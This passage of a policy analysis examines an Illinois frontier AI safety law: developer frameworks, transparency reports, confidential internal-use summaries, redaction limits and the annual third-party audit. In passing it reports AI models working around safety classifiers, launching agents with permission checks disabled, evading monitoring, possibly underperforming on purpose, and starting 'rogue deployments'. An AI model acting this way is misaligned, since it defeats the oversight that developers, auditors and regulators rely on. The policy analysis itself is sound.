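The consequences also depend on the company's own framework. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, carry out ambitious security research and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security good enough to stop the best-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone. Its promise to delay development if necessary applies only in limited circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

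Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of research, does not match the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Faster research does not in itself injure anyone, and it is not help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control. Anthropic has the threshold partly because faster research might bring all of those dangers closer, but a company could meet the Illinois requirements without measuring the pace of its research. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense rather than any statutory one. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's own proposal for regulation lists AI that automates its own research as a fourth catastrophic risk, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

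OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is much closer to the Act's. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can, without human direction, find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. A model would need this ability to carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, though the Act would also require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

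### Who should write the rules

Companies write the safety rules they have to follow under the Act, so a careless company can write undemanding ones. The quality of safety work varies a great deal. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest overall grade and failed three companies, including SpaceXAI (listed as xAI). The Act will require SpaceXAI to publish a framework, but will not require it to be as good as Anthropic's.

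Companies can also loosen their rules when the rules begin to constrain them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the critical cyber threshold. OpenAI still applied the threshold two weeks later, so this does not prove that it loosened its rules, but it was free to stop applying the threshold.

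Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic openly dropped this commitment in version 3.0, from February 2026, because it thought that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

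Defenders of the Act's approach reply that rules written into a statute would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a first step, because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Anthropic and OpenAI make similar arguments. Both companies benefit from the flexibility, but Anthropic's revisions to its own policy support the argument. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and no longer builds its recommendations around the "AI Safety Levels" that were central to earlier versions. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, it would now be enforcing categories that Anthropic has largely stopped using. The Act's own compute threshold is already becoming outdated in the same way.

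There is also a political argument that a bill with firm limits on risk might not have passed. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

However, the argument that rules go out of date applies to detailed technical rules in a statute, not to all outside standards. The legislature could have let IEMA-OHS set minimum requirements and revise them every year. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

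The legislature could also have required every framework to set a binding limit on risk. OpenAI already has such a rule. If a model's remaining risk is above the level the company considers acceptable, it does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. Each developer would still have chosen its own limit, so a reckless one could have set it too high. But the requirement would have needed no test or number that could go out of date, and it would have made every large developer state publicly how much risk it is prepared to take.

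## Model reports, internal-use summaries and redactions

The Act requires a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model that a developer deploys, so the public can learn what the developer found when it tested that model. A safety framework can't provide this information because it covers all of a developer's models at once.

### What a transparency report contains

Every frontier developer must report seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns safety testing, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue could fit its whole report on one page.

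A large frontier developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The four summaries must be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Illinois General Assembly did not define "machine-readable". A federal statute on government data uses the term for formats that a computer can easily process without human help and without losing any meaning. A long PDF might fail that standard, although a language model can read one. A developer that puts the required information in a system card counts as having met the two lists of contents, but the provision allowing this does not mention the format rule, which is in a separate paragraph. A company would be safest publishing a small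 structured data file alongside its card.

### A system card checked against the list

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good test of how much the Act would add to current practice. The two products have the same weights. Fable is available to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

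| Required item | What the card contains | Does it meet the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Anthropic's address, on the cover | Yes |
| Way to make contact | A link to a support page | Yes |
| Release date | A date on the cover | Yes, if that is also the release date |
| Languages | Describes Claude as multilingual, with quality that varies by language | In general terms |
| Kinds of output | Text only | Yes |
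| Intended uses | General use for Fable; vetted work in areas such as the life sciences for Mythos | In general terms |
| Restrictions | A link to the usage policy, and an account of what Fable blocks | Yes |
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks | Yes |
| Results | Meets the first of two weapons thresholds but not the second; low risk from misalignment and from automated research | Yes |
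| Outside evaluators | Most tests done in-house; METR and others tested the model too | Yes |
| Other steps | The same biological safeguards as for Fable 5; outside input into the launch decision | Yes |

Anthropic would have little to add beyond a list of languages and a plainer statement of intended uses. The same is probably true of its next card, from November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of that card, the commentator Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the section that describes the model and its training. Anthropic's separate announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is more direct about uses, saying that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. But it is unclear whether a developer can spread the required items over several documents.

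The September card has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons, although the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. The omission would not necessarily break the law, because a developer has to summarise the assessments it conducted under its own framework. If the framework does not call for a nuclear assessment, there may be nothing to summarise.

### How much the summaries reveal

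A company can report its results in full without making clear to readers why it reached its conclusion. For the November card, Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

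Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its second weapons threshold, CB-2, which covers the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, and he calls such judgments "a function of vibes". He rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not met its threshold for automated AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. The Act would not settle either dispute, because it requires companies to summarize their results but not to state what result would have changed their conclusion.

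The item on outside evaluators is also undemanding, since a sentence or two could describe the "extent" of their involvement. But their work can matter a great deal. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the separate filters for dangerous biology were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

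Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway. But the model itself had lost a layer of protection present in earlier versions, and an outside evaluator noticed in time for OpenAI to restore it. A transparency report that only named SecureBio would meet the requirement on outside evaluators without disclosing any of this. Readers would learn of it only if OpenAI treated the test as one of its own risk assessments and summarised the result, or if the evaluator was free to publish.

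### Models that only the company uses

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. But every three months, a large frontier developer must send IEMA-OHS a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies the agency and the Attorney General in writing.

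Unreleased models are a concern because a company usually has its newest model before the public does, and its staff may use it with fewer restrictions and give it access to valuable systems. The clearest case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's internal models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been if released with those safeguards.

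Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company knows about, or that appear only in particular contexts, is more likely to come from internal use than from external use. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, and very rare cases in which it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no goal of its own. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing side tasks undetected, which it treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

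The summaries could give the state its only regular information about such models, but the duty to send them has gaps. It applies to "any assessment", so a developer that has not assessed a model has nothing to send. The developer's framework should require some assessments, but if it requires only a few, the state will receive few summaries. The Act also does not expressly entitle IEMA-OHS to see the full assessment behind a summary or to stop the developer from using the model.

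AI companies can also release new models less than three months apart. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, its card for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on September 3, and its card for GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after that, on November 17. A company could begin using a model internally just after one summary and release it before the next was due.

The public will not see the summaries, because the legislature exempted them from the state's Freedom of Information Act and officials must limit access to people with a specific need to know. A company can be franker about a weakness if its rivals and potential attackers will not read about it, but outside researchers cannot check whether the summaries are any good. IEMA-OHS may include information relevant to model safety in its yearly report to the legislature, as long as doing so does not compromise trade secrets or security, so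 the public might get a general account of internal use from that report.

### False and misleading statements

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so it appears to cover interviews, blog posts and advertisements too. It could also apply to a company that exaggerated a model's dangers to make the product seem more impressive.

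A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer wrongly announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If the company had tested the model thoroughly, the statement would probably be exempt. If nobody had tested it, the chief executive's sincere belief in the claim would not be enough. A company that found dangerous capabilities but published only its reassuring results might break the rule even if every sentence it published was true, because the ban includes misleading statements.

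Broad judgments will be harder to challenge than claims about what a company did, such as which tests it ran and when. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The summary doesn't tie either term to a number, so the Attorney General would struggle to prove that either was false.

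### What companies may redact

A developer may redact a document it publishes under Section 10 only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It may not redact information merely to avoid embarrassment. For example, a company could withhold the exact prompt that got past its biological safeguards, but not the fact that testers got past them, unless revealing that fact would itself create a danger. Trade secret redactions will probably be the most disputed, because a company could argue that many details of its training and testing would help competitors.

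The published version must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must also keep the redacted information for five years. The Attorney General can examine these records later, and the yearly auditor can read the full text. Members of the public have no procedure for challenging a redaction they think is excessive.

The redaction rule matters less for transparency reports than for longer documents, because a large developer only has to summarise its risk assessments there and can omit details instead of redacting them. An omission does not trigger the duties to explain and to keep records, though a serious one could make the summary misleading. The rule also refers only to documents a developer publishes, so it does not seem to authorise redactions in the internal-use summaries, where the developer can also choose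 what to include.

Anthropic already publishes its risk reports in redacted form. The August report lists the scope of redactions among recent changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and has a section on how it covers unreleased models. The Illinois Act would require short public summaries and confidential summaries about internal use, but would not require Anthropic to publish a document like this report.

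### The first year under SB 53

California's SB 53 has required similar reports since January 1, 2026. In June, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In July, Anthropic published another for Opus 5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered three models. OpenAI treated all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research and a section on internal deployment, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers.

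It is hard to say how much of this is due to SB 53, because both companies published system cards before California required anything. Both also wrote frameworks specifically to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and these are better evidence of the law's influence. California also requires companies to send summaries about internal use to its Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot judge that part of the system.

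The best-known allegation of a breach came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and its tests had not shown that this one could.

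The dispute was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. In Illinois, an auditor would have to choose between the two readings, and a court might too. OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception if the Attorney General accused it of misdescribing its compliance, but that exception covers only statements. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, even if the company misread its own rules in good faith.

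## The annual third-party audit, step by step

Section 10(d) of the Act covers the annual audit, from hiring the auditor to publishing the report. It applies only to large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor facing a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would work under this subsection.

### Hiring the auditor

Each developer chooses its own auditor, without needing approval from IEMA-OHS. The Act doesn't require auditors to be licensed, but it limits whom a developer may hire and how it may pay them.

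The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that an early version would not stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. Amendments the following week clarified who could conduct audits.

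The neighbor is presumably now excluded, but the wording concerns the firm's past experience of hiring experts and does not literally require an expert on the audit team. A stricter earlier bill, Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required the auditor to use at least one specialist in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models. The Act does require the auditor to list the people involved, so readers can look for an expert among them.

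Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out a firm that owns shares in the developer or in which the developer has invested. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a firm that already tests the developer's models for a fee could also be its auditor. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) warns that selling a company other services, such as consulting or model evaluations, can bias a reviewer in that company's favor.

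Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), the two founders of an AI assurance company, write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act forbids auditors from having research relationships with the companies they examine. That seems too strong, because a research relationship need not involve money. The Act also requires auditors to disclose their staff's conflicts of interest, which suggests that the drafters expected some conflicts to remain.

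The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor may still want to be rehired the next year. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors, especially small firms that get much of their revenue from one client, have an incentive to keep large clients happy, although they also have reputations to protect. A developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire another firm the next year. It could apparently even dismiss an auditor halfway through an audit and start again with a new one, and the Act does not require it to disclose this.

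A New York bill from May 2026, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, would give the state more control. From 2029, developers could use only auditors accredited by a state office. The office could also temporarily bar an auditor's former employees from working for a developer.

### Access and security

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act.

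"Materials" clearly includes documents and probably includes test logs and other computer records, but it may not include conversations with staff. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four kinds: structural (such as organization charts), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews), and technical (such as monitoring systems and code). An auditor with only the organization chart and the written procedures could confirm that a company has a rule for investigating alarms from its monitoring system, but would struggle to find out whether anyone follows it. Employees also sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, though others keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

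The Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, so the developer and the auditor will probably negotiate this in their contract. If the developer refuses to hand something over, the auditor can disclose that in the report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed.

The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove material. These security rules must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Such rules are reasonable, since an auditor's laptop might contain a description of how the company guards its model weights, which would be useful to a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000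 and 2020. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt the rules they already have for outsiders who test their models or handle their weights.

However, the audit could be much weaker if strict rules stop the auditor from taking notes or copying logs. Auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached their conclusions. Without them, a colleague has little to check, and a different firm hired the next year has to start over. The drafters seem to have expected some notes to exist, because they exempted auditors' notes and work papers from public-records requests in case the state obtains them. A developer could protect its information and still keep the audit checkable by letting the auditor take notes and storing them on the developer's premises.

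### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains the duties to publish, follow and review a safety framework, along with the requirements for transparency reports and internal-use summaries, the ban on misleading statements and the limits on redaction. The auditor therefore does not have to check incident reporting (Section 15), registration (Section 18) or employee protections (Section 20).

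Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. Levi and colleagues, Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper limits it to the section on frameworks, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Wilson Sonsini refer to the framework requirements.

The Act's wording suggests that the audit is limited to Section 10. Under the audit subsection, the auditor may see everything published under "this Act" but checks compliance with "this Section". The best argument for a broader audit comes from Section 17, which lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. To qualify, the federal rule must require audits of a developer's risk assessments and its "critical safety incident reporting", with requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The drafters may therefore have thought the Illinois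 audit covered incident reporting, but a court would probably give more weight to the wording of the audit clause.

"Framework requirements" is also slightly too narrow a description of the audit's scope, because Section 10 has rules against misleading statements and excessive redaction too. The Act's audit clause does not mention these rules, but the audit covers them because they are in Section 10. Didech's earlier bill required the auditor to assess both, and the New York bill has similar instructions.

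The audit may cover some incident reporting indirectly, because the framework has a part on critical safety incidents. If a company's framework promises to report these incidents to the state on time, a late report would violate both the framework and Section 15, and the auditor should include it.

The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the Act does not define. Lawyers generally use it to mean meeting the essential parts of a requirement despite minor faults. A company that published a change to its framework a day after the 30-day deadline would presumably pass. But Section 10 and the penalty section require compliance, not just substantial compliance, so a company could get a favorable audit and still have broken the law. The Act does not make the auditor's opinion binding on the Attorney General.

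### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale for them and any recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them enough power;
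4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
6. the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

*Internal controls* are the routines a company uses to make sure it does what it is supposed to do. For example, its release system might block a model's launch until someone has filed all the required test results. DLA Piper points out that the Act does not define the term. Latham & Watkins thinks relevant controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, and set procedures for passing incidents up to senior management.

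The assessment of controls may turn out to be the most useful part of the report because it gives some idea of what will happen next, whereas the compliance finding covers the past. For example, a company might have run every promised test only because one conscientious employee kept reminding people. It would pass on compliance, but a good auditor would notice that the tests might stop when that employee left.

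The signature makes a named person answerable for the results, at least in reputation. But the Act's main civil penalties apply only to developers, and it sets no civil penalty for an auditor who certifies something false.

### Publication and timing

Once it has the report, the developer has 30 days to put a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website and to send the redacted copy to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General. The Act leaves the summary to the developer, which has an obvious interest in making it sound good, although the ban on misleading statements about compliance applies. Under the New York bill, the auditor would publish the summary.

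The auditor signs the report before the developer redacts it, so the auditor's certificate does not cover the redactions. The next year's auditor could check them, because the limits on redaction are part of Section 10.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. Wilson Sonsini takes this to mean the relevant model. DLA Piper takes it to mean any frontier model the developer deploys, which seems closer to the text, since each report is about a company rather than one model. Under that reading, a company that always had a frontier model deployed would have to keep every report indefinitely.

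The Act does not set a deadline for finishing an audit. The developer must "annually retain" an auditor, and the 30-day period starts only when the developer receives the report. If a company hired its first auditor in December 2028 and the work took six months, the public might not see the results until July 2029, a year and a half after the duty began. The Attorney General could object to a long delay, because a developer can be fined for failing to have an auditor "perform" an audit as well as for failing to hire one, but it is unclear how long the delay would have to be.

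The Act also does not define the period that an audit must cover. An auditor in January 2028 would have very little to examine, since the duty to follow a framework starts that month. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try a voluntary audit before the first compulsory one. Developers could then fix any problems the audit found without having to publish a report on them.

### Whether the state can see the full report

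IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General automatically receive the redacted report. The Act also requires the developer to give them access to the report "with redactions, upon request". As DLA Piper notes, the Act gives neither office an express right to the unredacted text. But the public-records exemption covers "any unredacted version" of the report in either office's possession, so the drafters evidently thought the state might hold one.

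The exemption might simply be a precaution in case a developer hands over the full report voluntarily or the Attorney General obtains it in a lawsuit. Or officials may be able to request a version with fewer redactions than the public one. Redactions must be "necessary", and it may not be necessary to hide a passage from officials who will keep it confidential. This would explain why the Act lets officials request a report they have already received. But this reading is far from certain, because the access clause refers to the same redactions that the Act permits in published documents.

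The legislature could have followed a clearer model, Didech's earlier bill, which would have let the Attorney General inspect the unredacted report on request. The New York bill has a similar rule. The General Assembly could still amend the Act before the first audits. When Pritzker signed it, Miller (2026) reported in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* that technology lobbyists were already planning to seek changes, though they may not want to give the Attorney General this access.

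### A worked example

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running three tests before every release. They check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, whether it can carry out a cyberattack on its own, and whether it can evade the developer's monitoring. In March the developer releases a model after running only the first two, because the software for the monitoring test had broken and managers did not want to postpone the launch. In its transparency report, the developer summarizes the two tests and states that it followed its framework.

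The auditor might begin by turning the framework into a list of things to check, which Homewood and colleagues call a control framework. Each release should have three sets of results dated before the launch. The auditor finds two sets for March and asks for the third, and the company produces messages about the broken software.

The auditor would probably report the missing test as a material deviation, because the company released the model without knowing whether it could evade monitoring. The report would give the company's reasons and might recommend that the release system block a launch until it has all three results. On internal controls, the auditor might add that the head of safety could object to a launch but not delay it.

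The overall verdict is harder to predict. One auditor might find that the company substantially complied with Section 10 because it did everything else correctly, while another might find that skipping a major safety test rules out substantial compliance. The Act does not settle this, so the list of deviations is more useful to readers than the verdict.

The public would see the redacted report and the company's summary, which might begin with "substantially complied". The company could black out details of how the monitoring test works, but it should not black out the fact that it skipped the test. It might argue that revealing an untested weakness would endanger the public, but that argument would be much weaker once it had run the test.

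The Attorney General would receive the same redacted report and could sue regardless of the auditor's overall verdict. The company could face the Act's main civil penalties for failing to follow its own framework, and the Attorney General could also challenge its statement that it had followed the framework. The company would struggle to claim good faith if the people who wrote that statement knew about the missing test. During a lawsuit, the Attorney General could ordinarily demand the full report and the messages behind it. But the Act does not expressly let the Attorney General order the company to run the test or withdraw the model.

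Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" for this reason, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. Such a roadmap would be very useful to an Attorney General's office with few AI specialists.

### Compliance and safety

Now suppose the company ran all three tests, and the model proved very good at evading monitoring. The framework does not specify what result would stop a release, so the company releases the model anyway. The auditor would find no deviation, because the company did everything it had promised.

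Scott Wisor of Secure AI had this problem in mind when he told Dougherty that outsiders should next evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model is ready for release. Homewood and colleagues call this kind of work an *adequacy review*, which examines whether a framework and the way a company carries it out are good enough for the risks. The Illinois audit is closer to what they call a *compliance review*.

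Wisor nevertheless called the law "a huge step forward", and there is a good case for starting with compliance, because it is much easier to establish whether a company ran a test than whether a risk is acceptable. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defends the limited audit partly because experts still disagree about how to measure safety. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be "unreasonable", or a 0.01% chance. The Act does not use the "unreasonable" standard, though Didech's earlier bill did. But an auditor would still need to answer NetChoice's question to judge whether a model is safe, which a compliance audit does not require.

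Compliance audits may also change what companies do. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. They add that audits can reassure a company that its rivals are taking precautions too, which matters because some developers judge acceptable risk partly by what competitors have released. In a memo, the sponsor of the New York bill argues that companies are tempted to cut corners because they think their rivals are doing so. Without independent checks, the sponsor adds, disputes about compliance "play out in the press", as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex did.

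However, the audit gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague. Homewood and colleagues fear that reviews of vague promises could become box-ticking. They recommend that companies replace optional wording with commitments to take specific actions under specific conditions, and that reviewers flag any promise too unclear to check. Didech's earlier bill would have required auditors to flag such promises. The Act does not, but an auditor could still report that a promise was too vague to assess, and the company would generally have to publish that finding.

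Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that rules like these should be "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability". He worries that modest standards will become permanent. The Act has no timetable for moving to adequacy reviews, and some developers may not have published an audit by January 1, 2029, when IEMA-OHS's first report to the legislature is due.

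## Who can carry out the audits, and by what standard

An Illinois auditor must both check whether a company follows its own procedures and understand AI safety tests well enough to spot flaws in them. Few organizations are good at both. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told The Center Square that traditional auditors or boutique firms specializing in AI evaluation could do the work. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, he gave the examples of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organizations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI.

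### Accountants and AI specialists

The accounting firms have an advantage because they have done similar work for decades. Much of the Illinois audit consists of comparing a company's records with its promises, for example by checking whether the right person approved a release. Financial auditors similarly check that payments received the approvals a company's rules require. The Big Four also have many thousands of staff and enough other clients to survive losing an AI developer.

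Accountants have much less experience with frontier AI. If a developer produces results showing that a model failed to evade monitoring, an accountant can confirm that the results predate the release. It would probably take a specialist to notice that the developer had tested a weaker version of the model, or that the model might have underperformed on purpose.

METR has that kind of expertise. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. But METR lists only about 25 technical staff on its website, and its research has mostly concerned what AI agents can and might do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler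 and colleagues, 2026) found that outside assessors in general also mostly test models and pay comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk.

AVERI may not want to carry out the audits. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI to set standards for audits.

Accountants and specialists could do the audits together. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting or consortia when no single organization has all the expertise. The Act seems to allow this, because an auditor can show competence through its experience of contracting with safety experts. An accounting firm could sign the report and pay specialists to examine the tests. A firm that has never worked with such specialists should start before its first audit.

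MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a client alert updated in August, explains the audit duty but doesn't name any firm that will perform the audits or mention any state guidance on how to do them.

### Who might fail the financial-interest rule

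The Act bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer but doesn't define "financial interest." The audit fee can't count as one, since the Act expects the developer to pay it, but other payments might.

A Big Four firm could easily have other business with a developer. A firm that resold the developer's models for a commission would have the clearest financial interest, because its income would rise with the developer's sales. Fees for tax advice are less obviously a financial interest, though they give the firm a similar reason not to offend its client. If the developer's shares trade publicly, the firm would also have to check whether it or its partners own any.

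METR is in a better position. Most of its income comes from donations, and it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does make significant free use of the companies' models, which might count as a financial interest under a strict reading of the Act. But METR uses the models for evaluations, research and engineering, and an auditor who wanted to rerun a company's tests would need access to its models anyway.

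METR does not take money from AI companies, so to audit developers it would have to either start charging them or find donors willing to pay for a service that the law requires companies to buy. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. A fund would make it harder for one company to punish an assessor by withholding money, but the assessors would still be paid by the industry.

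Transluce is one of the organizations OpenAI brought in to examine its models in November 2026. If OpenAI pays for that work, Transluce may face the same uncertainty as any other firm that tests a developer's models for a fee and then wants to audit that developer.

### What accountants mean by auditing standards

In American accounting, *generally accepted auditing standards* are the rules for how auditors do their work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issues them for audits of private companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, sets the equivalent rules for audits of companies with publicly traded shares. Auditors must be competent and independent, plan the work, understand the company's internal controls and gather enough evidence to support their opinion. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must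 qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Auditors can still disagree with each other, but a regulator or a court can judge their work against the same rules.

Financial auditors have one set of rules for how to check a company's accounts and another, *generally accepted accounting principles*, for what the accounts should look like. These principles include rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue.

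AI safety has no agreed equivalent of accounting principles or auditing standards. In Illinois, auditors measure each developer against its own framework, as if each company wrote its own definition of revenue. There is also no agreement on how to check compliance. Suppose a developer released 40 model variants in a year and had promised to test each one for dangerous capabilities. One auditor might look at the records for all 40, another might look at 10, and a third might rerun some of the tests to check the records. All three could report that the company had substantially complied, and readers would need to study the methods section to know how far to rely on each conclusion.

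This is partly because the field is so new. Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025, companies typically arranged outside evaluations through individual, confidential contracts, which makes it hard for common practices to develop. AI systems also change much faster than most things auditors examine. A company can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool in an afternoon, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

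Governments are still working out basic standards for outside evaluators. In June, the EU's AI Office was asking experts how independent these evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of the EU and nine countries including the United States, published guidance for evaluators in July in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). But the network works on measuring what AI systems can do, which is only part of what an Illinois auditor needs to know.

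### The proposed standards

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, to which METR (2025) reports its staff contributed, covers independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. These matter for an audit too, but an auditor would still need a method for checking whether a company had followed its procedures.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious system of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. An auditor at the lowest level takes much of what the company provides on trust, while one at the highest assumes the company might be trying to cheat.

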